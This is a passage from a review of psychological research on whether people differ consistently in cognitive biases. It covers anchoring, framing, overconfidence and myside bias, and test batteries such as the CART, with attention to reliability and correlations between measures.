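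The best forecast of how a person will respond to a new anchoring question is close to the group average. At an inter-item correlation of .126, a person's total on six questions would explain about 6 per cent of the variance on a seventh, and some of that would come from knowledge or a habit of guessing high. People may still differ in ways that a better test could detect. The existing experiments don't show whether such differences would be consistent across questions on one topic, such as prices, because a test of similar questions can't separate anchoring from knowledge of the topic.

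### Types of frame

Experiments on framing face another difficulty because "framing" covers several different effects. *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, by Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, sorted these effects into types that researchers still use.

Risky-choice framing describes the outcomes of a safe option and a gamble as gains or as losses, as in the disease problem. Attribute framing describes one property of a single thing in positive or negative terms. Levin and Lauriola's *A New Paradigm For Studying The Economic And Behavioral Consequences Of Framing* recounts an experiment in which people valued "80% lean" ground beef at 8 cents more per pound than "20% fat" beef. Goal framing applies to messages that encourage an action. For example, a leaflet might stress either what patients gain by getting screened or what they lose by not getting screened.

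In *A New Look at Framing Effects*, Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2002) tested whether people who are susceptible to one type of framing (risky-choice, attribute or goal) are also susceptible to the others. They gave 102 people problems of all three types, with the positive and negative versions a week apart. Attribute and risky-choice framing had reliable average effects, but goal framing did not. Some people showed no framing effect, though the averages represented most individuals fairly well. People's scores on the three types were not significantly related.

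A sample of 102 could easily miss a moderate relationship. With reliabilities of .40, an underlying correlation of .50 would appear as only .20, which a study of this size would have about an even chance of detecting. The results make it unlikely that one strong trait governs susceptibility to all framing, but they do not show that susceptibilities to the different types are unrelated.

Thibodeau and Flusberg, in *Are all Framing Effects Created Equal?*, found the same pattern when they compared a classic risky-choice task with a task framed by a metaphor. Participants' performance on the two tasks was unrelated in both the United States and India. Participants did only one task of each kind, so noisy scores could again hide a link. Still, neither study found evidence that a person's response to one type of frame predicts their response to another.

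### Why the adult framing test is more reliable than the youth test

One test of framing comes from a set of tasks for young people that measures decision-making competence, the ability to follow the rules of sound decision-making. The test has five pairs of problems, and the score is the number of pairs on which a person makes the same choice both times. *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) reports an alpha of .30 in a first sample of 19-year-olds and .19 in a later one. Only two of the five pairs describe the same outcomes or attributes in positive and negative terms. The other three use different kinds of frame, and the test's designers suspected that the mixture measured more than one thing.

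The adult version has fourteen pairs, all of the positive-or-negative kind. Its alpha was .62 in a community sample and .70 among 214 people tested at age 30. Much of the improvement over the shorter version, though not all of it, comes from length, because longer tests are more reliable. The adult test is 2.8 times as long, so by the Spearman–Brown formula an alpha of .19 would rise to .40, and an alpha of .30 to .55, even if the new pairs were no better than the old ones. The improvement is therefore limited evidence that susceptibility is stable within one type of frame but not across types.

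The designers also changed how people answer. In the youth test, participants choose one of two options, while in the adult test they rate their preference on a six-point scale. With only two options, someone who moves from a slight preference for A to a slight preference for B looks the same as someone who reverses completely, and someone who moves from a strong to a slight preference for A looks consistent. The scale records these differences, which may have improved reliability regardless of the type of frame. We can't tell how much each change contributed because the designers made them all at once.

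Berthet notes that the fourteen pairs in the adult test are of two types, seven risky-choice problems and seven attribute problems. The whole set could have an alpha of .70 even if people had a separate susceptibility to each type, so the alpha does not conflict with the 2002 experiment, which found no relationship.

### Reliable inconsistency

The adult test takes the absolute difference between a person's two ratings, while Berthet prefers the signed difference. He calculated alpha both ways in two experiments. The first used his original four problems, and the second used eight pairs in which the two versions of each problem had slightly different stories. For example, one version described an autonomous vehicle heading for a crowd, and the other described a train about to derail near a village. Berthet expected this to make people less likely to notice the match and repeat their first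 answer.

The last column gives the average correlation between pairs that each alpha implies, which allows a comparison of tests of different lengths.

| Test | Pairs | Scoring | Alpha | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youth, later sample | 5 | Number of consistent choices | .19 | .04 |
| Youth, first sample | 5 | Number of consistent choices | .30 | .08 |
| Adult, community sample | 14 | Absolute difference | .62 | .10 |
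| Adult, age 30 | 14 | Absolute difference | .70 | .14 |
| Berthet, same story | 4 | Signed difference | .15 | .04 |
| Berthet, same story | 4 | Absolute difference | .50 | .20 |
| Berthet, different stories | 8 | Signed difference | .74 | .26 |
| Berthet, different stories | 8 | Absolute difference | .81 | .35 |

In both of Berthet's experiments, the absolute difference gave the higher alpha, but that does not necessarily make it the better measure. Some people use the ends of a rating scale and others stay near the middle. If both change their minds at random, the first might go from 1 to 6 and the second from 3 to 4. The first person will have larger absolute differences on every problem and will reliably score as more susceptible to framing, even if the wording influenced neither of them. Careless people would also reliably get high scores. Like the habit of guessing high in anchoring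 experiments, these habits can make a score consistent without making it a measure of the bias.

The signed difference largely avoids this problem, so its alpha of .74 in the second experiment is the best evidence here that people differ consistently in how strongly framing affects them. Doubling the length of the first test would have raised its alpha only from .15 to .26, so the additional pairs cannot explain the rest of the increase. The average framing effect also grew, from 0.23 to 1.05 standard deviations, which fits Berthet's view that people in the first experiment had noticed which problems matched and kept their answers consistent.

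Comparing the two experiments calls for caution, however, because the samples differed as well as the problems. The first tested students with an average age of about 18, and the second tested paid adults with an average age of 33. Everyone in the second experiment also saw all the gain versions at the beginning and all the loss versions at the end. Someone who became more willing to gamble as the session went on, perhaps out of boredom, would have positive differences on all eight pairs. That consistency would raise alpha even though the wording hadn't caused it. Presenting the loss versions first to half of the participants would show how much the order matters.

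Other tests give very different results. The review by Berthet and de Gardelle lists a reliability of .66 for a test with eleven pairs. For tests with eight pairs, it lists .76 and .85 from one study but .35, .17 and .24 from another. The eight-pair figures imply correlations between pairs from about .02 to .42. With a correlation of .02, a person's response to one problem barely helps predict their response to the next. Three or four pairs would be enough for a reliability of .70 if the correlation were .42.

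Susceptibility to framing appears more stable across items than susceptibility to anchoring, at least for some sets of risky-choice problems. People who are swayed by the wording of a story about a runaway vehicle may also tend to be swayed by the wording of one about taxes. The evidence does not extend to other types of framing. Someone whose choice in the disease problem depends on the wording may still value beef the same whether it is labeled "80% lean" or "20% fat".

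## Overconfidence and myside bias across subjects

Researchers have tested whether overconfidence and myside bias are stable across subjects, and the two differ less than everyday impressions suggest. People readily describe someone they know as overconfident, as if this were a trait that applied to every subject. Myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence and arguments by whether they favour one's own view, seems to depend more on the topic. Someone who can't be fair about immigration may weigh arguments about tuition fees calmly.

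### Three forms of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish three errors that are all called overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one did, as when a student believes she got five of ten quiz questions right but got only three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high relative to others, as when a student guesses that she came top of a class in which half the others beat her. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is correct. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains a figure such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the true figure less than half the time.

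The usual measure of overconfidence, a two-option quiz with a confidence rating for each answer, can't separate overestimation from overprecision. Someone who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur and not a precious stone both overestimates their chance of scoring the point and holds the belief too firmly. About three-quarters of the overestimation studies that Moore and Healy found used such ratings.

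Overestimation and overplacement can move in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their scores but think that others did better, and on easy tasks they tend to do the reverse. Moore and Healy's explanation is that after a quiz, people know their own scores imperfectly and other people's scores less well, so they keep both guesses close to what they expected beforehand, especially the guess about others. If everyone expected 5 out of 10 and got 2, a typical person might guess 3 for themselves and 4 for everyone else. They would overestimate their score by one point but place themselves one point below average. If everyone got 8, the guesses might be 7 and 6, which is underestimation combined with overplacement.

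The reversal concerns averages, so it doesn't tell us whether the people who overestimate most on a given quiz also overplace most. They probably will, partly for arithmetical reasons. A common formula for overplacement is:

overplacement = (own estimated score − estimated average) − (own actual score − actual average)

Overplacement equals a person's overestimation of their own score minus their error in estimating the average score. A careless guess about their own score therefore changes both overestimation and overplacement, which raises the correlation between them when they come from the same quiz.

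### The same people on several subjects

Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, make the strongest case for a general tendency. They report reliable differences between people in each of the three forms of overconfidence, and a common core, "core overconfidence", that is stable over short and long periods. The same team's 2023 work used questions on geography, history, literature and science. The three forms correlated at .22 to .59, according to Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024), whose paper has the same title.

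Other researchers have correlated the same form of overconfidence across different tasks. Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999) used various tests in *Overconfidence*, including one on life expectancy in different countries. West and Stanovich (1997) compared overestimation on a general-knowledge test with overestimation of skill at sliding pennies into a target zone. Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999) compared overconfidence about general knowledge with overconfidence about memory of a witnessed event.

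Binnendyk and Pennycook gave 302 online participants three tests and asked them after each one to estimate their score. One test consisted of blurred images that people had to identify after a glimpse. Another had six questions on probability and arithmetic. The third had six questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as which place a runner is in after passing the person in second. (The runner is in second place, not first.)

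Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, used tasks with less in common. They had 381 American baseball fans predict the winners of ten games, solve ten visual reasoning puzzles and guess the weights of ten people from photographs. After each task, the fans estimated their own score, the average score and the spread of scores.

| Study | Tasks | Form | Correlation between tasks |
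|---|---|---|---|
| Klayman and colleagues | Various tests, including life expectancies | Overestimation | About .5 |
| West and Stanovich | General knowledge, sliding pennies | Overestimation | .07 to .24 |
| Bornstein and Zickafoose | General knowledge, eyewitness memory | Overestimation | .3 |
| Binnendyk and Pennycook | Blurred images, numeracy, trick questions | Overestimation | .14 to .32 |
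| Li and colleagues | Baseball, visual puzzles, weights | Overestimation | −.01 to .22 |
| Li and colleagues | Baseball, visual puzzles, weights | Overplacement | .01 to .19 |
| Li and colleagues | Baseball, visual puzzles, weights | Overprecision | Above .6 |

Most of these correlations are positive but small. When 138 of the baseball fans returned for a second round, which added a fourth task, the average correlations were again low for overestimation (.15) and overplacement (.19) and high for overprecision (.65). Jonsson and Allwood's 2003 study, sometimes cited in the same debate, found consistent calibration on verbal and visual reasoning tests two weeks apart, but this is evidence of stability over time, not across domains.

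The high figure for overprecision is less impressive than it seems. The fans used eleven sliders to estimate what percentage of participants had earned each score from 0 to 10. Li and colleagues subtracted the variance of each person's answer from the true variance of the scores. The true variance on any one task is the same for everybody, so people's rank order depends only on how widely they spread the sliders. Someone who likes to put a little on every slider will do so for baseball, puzzles and weights. On average the fans spread their answers too widely, so as a group they weren't overprecise.

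Noise probably weakens the measured relationship for the other two forms. Each score rests on one estimate per task, and the fans predicted baseball games no better than chance. In Binnendyk and Pennycook's data, correcting for unreliability raises the correlation between the numeracy and trick-question scores from .32 to .53, but their corrected correlations with the image task are only .27 and .19. So people who overestimate themselves on one kind of reasoning problem tend to do so on another, but this tendency extends less to recognising pictures.

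Lawson and colleagues acknowledge that correlations between individual measures tend to be modest, so the dispute is partly about what to conclude from them. If twelve measures of overconfidence correlate with each other at .20, their total score has a reliability of .75, and a researcher can reasonably say that it measures a lasting trait. Yet the same total would correlate at only .39 with a thirteenth such measure, leaving 85 per cent of the variance on the new task unexplained. Both sides can be right, because a general tendency may exist and still poorly predict how overconfident someone will be about a particular subject.

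### Why confidence carries over better than overconfidence

People's confidence, regardless of whether they are right, is more consistent across tasks. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (2020) reports the average confidence of 181 people on tests of executive function, memory for events, general knowledge and visual perception. Five of the six correlations between tasks were significant, at .21 to .39. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (2026) reviews evidence for a broad confidence factor across general knowledge, logic and perception. People with more cognitive ability tend to be more confident, but ability and confidence are distinct.

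An overconfidence score is confidence minus accuracy, and accuracy depends on what a person knows and which questions the researcher asks. If confidence correlates at .40 between two subjects, and accuracy in each subject varies just as much between people but is unrelated to anything else, the two overconfidence scores will correlate at only .20. Subtracting accuracy doubles the variance of each score without adding anything that the scores share.

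Binnendyk and Pennycook had about 250 people take different halves of the same tests 15 days apart. On the blurred images, people's estimates of their own scores were more consistent between sessions (a correlation of .54) than their overconfidence (.35) or their actual scores (.05). In a second study with 241 people, estimates on the numeracy test correlated at .63 between sessions and overconfidence at .18.

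Overconfidence scores can also correlate across tests simply because accuracy does. Suppose everyone reports 80 per cent confidence on every test. Each person's overconfidence score is then 80 minus their percentage correct, so the worse they do, the higher they score. People who do well on one reasoning test often do well on another, so their overconfidence scores would correlate even though nobody differed in confidence. To address this, Lawson and colleagues reduce the correlations in accuracy between tasks as far as they can, and report that differences in overconfidence remain.

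Confidence alone is a poor measure of overconfidence. Li and colleagues argue that overconfidence is by definition a comparison with the truth, and a person who is highly confident because they know the subject shows no bias. Binnendyk and Pennycook designed the blurred-image task to get around this problem. People see each image for a fraction of a second and choose between two answers, such as a chimpanzee and a baseball player. They average about 5.9 out of 10, slightly above the 5 expected from guessing, and those who think they did well do no better than the rest. Since hardly anyone has good grounds for a high estimate of their score, the estimate can serve as a measure of overconfidence.

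People who gave higher estimates of their own performance were more likely to believe conspiracy theories (.34) and were worse at telling true news headlines from false ones (−.28). The second result is more informative because half the headlines were true, so a habit of giving high ratings would not explain it. The estimates were designed to capture general overconfidence, but they correlated at only .25 with overestimation on the numeracy test and .18 with overestimation on the trick questions, so they explain about 6 and 3 per cent of the variance respectively.

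Researchers from both sides of the dispute then ran a joint study, *Is Overconfidence a Trait?*, with 942 American adults. They agreed on the tests and registered their predictions in advance. Several of the tasks were new ones on which performance was supposed to be random. Confidence correlated robustly across the tasks, and the researchers conclude in the abstract that overconfidence "might be a trait". Li and colleagues, who took part, note as a weakness that people gave the same kind of probability rating on every task. Some of the correlation may therefore come from how people use that scale.

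Li and colleagues asked 242 people to estimate their score on the blurred images and then show how certain they were in four ways: a seven-point rating, a bet of up to a dollar, a 90 per cent range and a set of probabilities for each possible score. If people consult a single sense of certainty, the four answers should agree fairly well. They correlated at .11 on average, compared with .46 in a simulation of people with coherent beliefs and similarly noisy answers. When Li and colleagues repeated this with 163 basketball fans predicting a championship game, the average rose only to .20. So even if a person's confidence on one rating scale is consistent between history and science, a different measure of confidence may not give the same result.

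*Confidence—More a Personality or Ability Trait?* compares people's confidence ratings during a test with their descriptions of how confident they are in general. The ratings form a stable factor closely related to ability, while the self-descriptions are more closely related to emotional stability. A developer who wanted to know how confident a rater will be about medical answers would learn more from the rater's confidence on other questions than from a personality questionnaire.

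Twin studies are another way to look for a lasting tendency. In a sample of 1,120 twins, Tymula (2025), in *Heritability of different measures of overconfidence*, attributes about 19 per cent of the variation in overestimation and 17 per cent of that in overplacement to genes. Most of the rest comes from influences that twins do not share. Such estimates usually count measurement error among those influences, so their large share could mean that genes and upbringing matter little or that the scores are noisy.

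### The same person can be overconfident and well calibrated

Rank order aside, the size of the bias changes a great deal with the questions. Binnendyk and Pennycook's participants got an average of 2.8 of the six trick questions right but thought they had got 4.4. On the six numeracy questions, they averaged 3.3 and estimated 3.3. Subtracting their 1.6-point overestimate on the trick questions from their numeracy estimates would have made an accurate average estimate 1.6 points too low.

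Researchers can produce such differences without meaning to. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* summarises an argument that overconfidence comes partly from researchers choosing tricky questions. Many people would guess that a country's best-known city is its capital, and this guess is usually right. If a quiz includes only exceptions, such as Australia, where the capital is Canberra rather than Sydney, people who follow this sensible rule look overconfident. When researchers draw questions at random from a natural set, such as all pairs of capitals and other cities, overconfidence often shrinks or disappears. A person's score therefore depends on both the person and how the questions were chosen.

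### Myside bias from one issue to the next

In 2003 Toplak and Stanovich asked students to give arguments for and against their own position on three issues. On average, the students gave more arguments for their own side on each issue, but a student's bias on one issue did not predict their bias on the others. In 2013 Stanovich, West and Toplak argued that the size of myside bias has very little to do with intelligence and depends mainly on the belief in question and how strongly the person holds it.

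Myside bias may be unusual among biases. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) reviews 25 years of work with a questionnaire on how willing people are to consider evidence against their beliefs and to delay a conclusion. High scorers do better on many tests of bias, including framing problems and the gambler's fallacy, often even after researchers control for intelligence. But the scores do not predict who avoids myside bias, even though the questions describe something close to avoiding it.

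One likely reason is that the questions don't specify a belief. A person can sincerely agree that beliefs should change with new evidence while thinking about which supermarket has the better deli counter. Stanovich and Toplak doubt that the same person would agree so readily if the belief were that they voted the right way in the 2020 presidential election. They suspect that religious people often think of their faith when they read the word "belief", while secular people think of something easier to give up. In one study, replacing "belief" with "opinion" weakened the questionnaire's correlation with religious belief from −.42 to −.20. People's answers therefore partly reflect which belief they have in mind, as one would expect if openness varies with the subject.

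Later attempts to find a myside-prone personality have had little success. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (2025) reports no significant relationship between myside bias and seven traits that were expected to matter, including narcissism, self-esteem and neuroticism. Open-minded thinkers showed slightly more myside bias, but this link disappeared after adjustment for party affiliation. With the same adjustment, people who readily admit that they might be wrong showed a little less bias (−.17).

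Knowledge of the subject may matter more. In *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts* (2026), students read texts that took opposing positions on a scientific controversy. Those who knew more beforehand paid more balanced attention to the two sides and later gave a more balanced set of arguments. Other researchers have found that people with more scientific knowledge use it to defend what they already think, so knowledge doesn't always help. Either way, a student's knowledge varies by subject, so a student who reads evenly about one controversy might not do so about the next.

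### Noise and reasonable prejudice

The 2003 result has the same weakness as the experiment on types of framing. A bias score for one issue is the difference between two small counts of arguments, so it is probably noisy enough to hide a moderate relationship between scores on different issues.

A deeper objection is that favouring one's own view can be reasonable. Suppose a study tests whether a policy works, and before seeing the result, readers think the study is equally likely to be sound or worthless. A sound study reports the truth, while a worthless one is equally likely to report either result. The study reports that the policy doesn't work. By the laws of probability, a reader who was 90 per cent sure that the policy works should now give the study a 17 per cent chance of being sound, while a reader who was only 10 per cent sure should give it 64 per cent. Both readers are right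 to judge the study by how well it fits their own view.

The first reader's confidence in the policy should still fall from 90 to 75 per cent. Someone who dismisses the study and stays at 90 has made an error, but a researcher who looks only at how people rate the study can't distinguish that person from one who updates correctly. The calculation also takes the initial 90 per cent as given. If that figure came from party loyalty rather than evidence, the reader can do the calculation correctly and still be wrong. Listing more arguments for one's own side is also ambiguous evidence of bias, since people may hold a view because they know more arguments for it.

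### Climate and migration

Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these problems in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* by using claims that are definitely true or false. They asked Germans to judge statements about climate and energy and about migration and domestic security. The correct answer suits the left for half the statements and the right for the other half. For example, it is true that summer sea ice in the Arctic covered about a third more area in 1980 than it does today, which suits the left, and that an electric car takes more energy to build than one with a combustion engine, which suits the right.

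For each set, accuracy is:

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Someone who accepts 84 per cent of the true claims and 16 per cent of the false ones in the left-leaning set has a d′ of 2. If the same person accepts 69 and 31 per cent in the right-leaning set, their d′ for that set is 1. The difference of one point is that person's left-wing bias. People who know little about politics will have a low d′ in both sets, so the difference can separate bias from ignorance. This bias score was only weakly related to education and political knowledge.

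In Stolp and colleagues' second study, with 1,359 people, bias on climate and bias on migration were moderately correlated. They take this as a sign that biased evaluation does not depend only on the issue. That is fair, but the correlation doesn't show that some people are more prone to myside bias than others. The score runs from left to right, so it reflects which side a person favours as well as how strongly. If half the participants favoured the left by exactly one point on both issues and the other half favoured the right by one point, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though everyone was equally biased.

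A better test would compare only people on the same side, to see whether those with the largest gap on climate also have the largest gap on migration. It would also help to measure how strongly they feel about each issue. If conviction drives the bias, people who care deeply about both issues will be biased on both, and the correlation between the two gaps should shrink once researchers control for conviction. These people would seem prone to myside bias in general but might still be fair about a subject they don't care about.

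A person's confidence on history questions helps predict their confidence on science questions, as long as the rating scale stays the same. To predict how someone will judge evidence on a new issue, it is more useful to know which side they are on and how much they care. Still, the data don't support a simple contrast between overconfidence as a general bias and myside bias as a topical one, because people's myside biases on climate and migration are related, while overestimation on one task does little to predict overestimation on another.

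## Test batteries that measure many biases in the same people

Researchers give the same people a battery of tests, each measuring a different bias, and look at how the scores correlate. This helps show whether people who are prone to one bias are also prone to others. If the correlations were high, a developer could test a rater for one bias and draw conclusions about many.

### Random slips and lasting differences

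The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West used such batteries in the 1990s in a dispute about how rational people are. Some of their opponents held that people reason soundly and that the errors in experiments are momentary slips from distraction or carelessness. Stanovich and West replied that such slips would be random. A person who slipped on a logic problem would be no more likely than anyone else to slip on a probability problem, so scores on different tasks would not correlate.

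In two studies, scores on eight reasoning tasks correlated with one another at .25 to .40, and more strongly after correcting for measurement error. In one task, people judged whether an obviously false conclusion follows from its premises. For example, "whales walk" does follow from "all mammals walk" and "whales are mammals." In another, they chose between relying on a large survey of car buyers and relying on one friend's emotional testimony.

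Purely random slips could not produce such correlations, but some people can be consistently more careless than others. Someone who rushes through every questionnaire will make more slips than other people on all eight tasks. The tasks also left out framing, anchoring and overconfidence, so they don't show whether those biases are correlated.

Stanovich and West also claimed that intelligence tests leave out much of good thinking. *What intelligence tests miss* (Stanovich and West, 2014) defines rational thinking as choosing actions that serve one's goals and holding beliefs that fit the evidence. IQ tests measure neither directly. The paper reports that in university samples, intelligence correlates at only about .20 to .35 with various tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning, and hardly at all with myside bias. Stanovich and West therefore set out to build a test that would give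 people a "rationality quotient" alongside their IQ.

### The rationality quotient

Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak published the result, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), in their 2016 book *The Rationality Quotient*. The CART has 20 subtests and takes up to three hours.

| Part of the CART | Subtests | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic and scientific reasoning | 2 | Base rates, sample size, the gambler's fallacy, testing hypotheses |
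| Resisting a tempting answer, measured directly | 4 | Trick questions, belief bias, misleading ratios, working through all possibilities |
| Resisting a tempting answer, measured indirectly | 6 | Framing, anchoring, overconfidence, myside bias, inconsistent preferences, impatience about money |
| Useful knowledge | 4 | Numeracy, financial literacy, expected value, common risks |
| Harmful beliefs | 4 | Superstition, conspiracy theories, hostility to science, self-defeating attitudes |

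Four more questionnaires, on thinking styles such as open-mindedness, do not count toward the total.

One subtest consists of trick questions. For example, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The right answer is 5 pence, but many people answer 10 pence, which would make the bat £1.10 and the total £1.20. The arithmetic is easy, so a wrong answer suggests that the person did not check the first number that came to mind.

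Stanovich and West illustrate probability problems with an imaginary virus that infects one person in 1,000. A test detects every infection but also comes out positive for 5 per cent of people who don't have the virus. When asked how likely it is that a randomly chosen person with a positive result is infected, people most often answer 95 per cent. The correct answer is about 2 per cent, because among 1,000 people, one has the virus and about 50 of the other 999 also test positive, which makes the chance 1 in 51. People who answer 95 per cent show base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how common something is.

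Each CART subtest has its own scoring rule, according to *notes on the rationality quotient toward a test of rational thinking* (2017), from the blog Scattered Thoughts. On probability problems, the CART accepts a wide range of answers because it tests whether people get the right magnitude or direction. The framing subtest rewards consistency, and overconfidence is scored with the usual measure, the gap between confidence and accuracy.

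Stanovich's team gave the full CART to 350 paid volunteers in a laboratory and 397 online workers. Of the two central subtests, probabilistic and statistical reasoning had a reliability of .75 and scientific reasoning had a reliability of .67. The team attributes these fairly low figures to each subtest combining several skills that people learn separately. For the same reason, they do not expect a general factor of rationality. Teaching someone to solve the virus problem, for instance, should not make them more patient about money.

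*Associations among the Subtests*, a chapter of the book, describes a short version with 11 of the 20 subtests, which takes most people less than two hours. In *Psychometric properties of the short-form CART* (2021), Tillema, Bouwmeester and colleagues examined whether each of these subtests, plus a questionnaire on open-minded thinking, measures one thing. They gave a Dutch translation to 185 first-year engineering students and checked whether students who answered a hard question correctly also tended to answer the easier ones correctly. The coefficient H is 1 if this always holds and 0 if the questions are unrelated, and researchers usually require at least .3.

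Only two of the twelve sets of questions passed as a whole, those on numeracy and conspiracy beliefs. In three others, some of the questions formed a scale. The remaining seven included both central subtests, with an H of .12 for probabilistic reasoning and .05 for scientific reasoning. The students left many questions blank, and Tillema and colleagues counted the remaining blanks in the reasoning subtests as wrong answers. That should have made the questions seem more alike, because a student who skipped several got zero on all of them. The blanks therefore probably don't explain the low values. The result fits the team's description of these subtests as mixtures of skills. It also means that two students with the same score on scientific reasoning may make quite different errors.

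### How much of it is intelligence?

The CART total correlates at .695 with a short test of verbal ability made up of analogies, antonyms and a word checklist. In a review of *The Rationality Quotient*, Ritchie (2017) argues that this contradicts the claim that intelligence tests miss rationality. The two scores share 48 per cent of their variance (.695 squared), and Ritchie expects that a fuller intelligence test, or an analysis that removed measurement error, would have given a higher figure. If both scores had a reliability of .85, for example, the corrected correlation would be .82.

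Ritchie also faults the book for not testing whether the CART predicts anything that IQ does not. Without such a test, the CART may be measuring an already known ability under a new name. Stanovich answers, in an interview that Hale published as *Rationality Quotient* (2016), that the team wanted to measure rational thinking in its own right, not to build a better intelligence test or add to the predictions of existing ones. According to Scattered Thoughts, the book also argues that dyslexia is a useful concept even though reading comprehension correlates at .6 to .7 with IQ, because some intelligent people read poorly. *Intelligence and Rationality* (2019), a later handbook chapter by the CART's developers, still treats the two as separate concepts.

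A correlation of .695 allows for intelligent people who reason badly, as Ritchie accepts. But whether rationality is worth testing separately in practice depends on what it predicts, not on how it is defined.

The subtests also differ widely in how strongly they correlate with intelligence. Stanovich told Hale that probabilistic reasoning, scientific reasoning, the trick questions and financial literacy tend to correlate with it at .50 or more. Overconfidence and myside bias both correlate at .38, framing at .28 and patience about money at only .06. The figure for myside bias is hard to reconcile with the 2014 claim that this bias is virtually independent of intelligence. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that the CART measures myside bias by having people rate arguments, so general skill at judging arguments may improve the score.

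Noisy scores can also produce low correlations. If the framing subtest had a reliability of .50 and the intelligence test one of .85, their correlation of .28 would rise to .43 after correction for unreliability. But the way the CART measures framing may inflate this correlation. Stanovich and West find that framing effects are largely unrelated to intelligence when different groups see the two versions of a problem. When everyone sees both versions, as in the CART, more intelligent people may be better at noticing that they have seen the problem before.

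### Decision-making competence and its single factor

The youth and adult framing tests discussed earlier each belong to an older battery that measures decision-making competence. The adult battery has five other tests, which cover sunk costs, over- and underconfidence, knowledge of social norms, the ability to apply a given rule when choosing, and consistency in judging risks. Someone is inconsistent, for example, if they think an accident is more likely in the next year than in the next five years. The youth battery has a seventh test, which measures whether people's choices between gambles stay the same when the steps leading to the outcome change.

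Researchers use factor analysis to find out whether such tests have something in common. They try to explain the correlations among many tests with a few unobserved scores called factors. A test's loading is its correlation with a factor. If a single factor accounts for everything the tests share, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of .6 and .5 should correlate at .30. One factor is not enough if three tests of probability correlate strongly with each other, and so do three tests of superstition, but the two groups are unrelated. The researcher then adds a second factor. The best-known factor is *g*, or general intelligence, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others.

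For both decision-making batteries, researchers settled on one factor. It explained 30 per cent of the variance in the adult tests and 25 per cent in the youth tests, according to Aczel and colleagues, who describe these figures as more promising than those for other collections of biases. They also report the average correlation between the tests, which was only .16 for adults and .12 for young people. The two sets of figures are nearly equivalent. If *k* tests all correlate at *r*, the share of variance that a single component can explain is:

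share explained = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

A single factor explains 30 per cent of the variance in six tests that correlate at .16 with one another, and 25 per cent in seven tests that correlate at .12. Even with six unrelated tests, it would explain 17 per cent. A factor that explains 30 per cent of the variance is therefore compatible with very weak links between the biases.

The adult total nevertheless correlates at .61 with Raven's Matrices, a test of reasoning with abstract patterns, and at .50 with reading comprehension. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, cite these figures from the battery's developers. Given how weakly the six tests correlate with each other, the link with Raven's suggests that much of what they share is general reasoning ability. That isn't all they share, because people with lower decision-making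 competence report more bad life outcomes even after researchers control for performance on tests like Raven's. Ritchie wanted this kind of evidence for the CART.

### Reliable scores that barely correlate

Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov's *Individual differences in cognitive biases* (2015) provides the strongest evidence against a general proneness to bias. They tested 243 undergraduates on anchoring, belief bias, overconfidence, hindsight bias, base-rate neglect, the sunk cost effect and outcome bias, which is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. On average, the students showed all seven biases. Every test except the one for hindsight bias had a reliability (alpha) above .70, but the correlations between the biases were all below .20.

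Measurement error can explain only a little of this. Correcting for it would raise a correlation of .20 only to about .29, so two biases would share about 8 per cent of their variance. In a blog post also called *Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, Teovanović gives a slightly higher ceiling of .25, which rises to .36 after correction, or 13 per cent shared variance. Teovanović adds that the tests had dozens of questions per bias on average, so the scores did not depend on one or two odd items.

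A test can have a high alpha even if its scores partly reflect something other than the bias. For example, an anchoring score may partly reflect a reluctance to revise answers, which has no obvious effect on sunk costs or belief bias. This reluctance would raise the anchoring test's alpha and lower its correlations with the other tests, and the usual correction for unreliability could not undo this. People's underlying biases may therefore be somewhat more closely related than the corrected correlations indicate.

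Studies with a single question per bias find even weaker correlations but are harder to interpret. Aczel and colleagues wrote two versions of a survey with one question on each of 13 biases, and 1,279 people, mostly Hungarian students, took one or the other. To make the questions comparable, the researchers set them all in the world of business and gave each of them four possible answers. In one, a broker who closes 60 per cent of deals in the long run has just failed nine times in a row, and people have to say how likely the tenth deal is to succeed. (The intended answer is still 60 per cent.)

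The total scores had alphas of .37 and .23, which imply average correlations between the biases of about .04 and .02. The groupings also changed with the wording, as anchoring formed its own factor in one version but shared a factor with base-rate neglect in the other. The wording also changed how difficult the questions were. In one version 49 per cent of people avoided the anchoring error, compared with 76 per cent in the other.

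Aczel and colleagues suspected that their rewriting might have spoiled the questions, so they ran a second experiment with published ones. They collected three versions of a question for each of seven biases and divided them among three surveys. The participants were 527 English speakers. The surveys' alphas were .08, .16 and almost exactly zero, and different biases again grouped together in each survey. On the question about sample size, 28 per cent of answers were correct in one survey, 17 per cent in another and 82 per cent in the third, although researchers had used the three versions interchangeably.

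These results are a good reason not to add up single questions into a total score, but they are weaker evidence about people's underlying tendencies. Single anchoring questions correlate with each other at only about .13. If questions about other biases are equally noisy, single questions about two perfectly correlated biases would also correlate at only about .13. Factor analysis is unstable when correlations are this low, and several of the factors in both experiments consisted almost entirely of one question. Each person also saw only one version of the survey, so the experiments can't show whether people's ranking would change with the wording.

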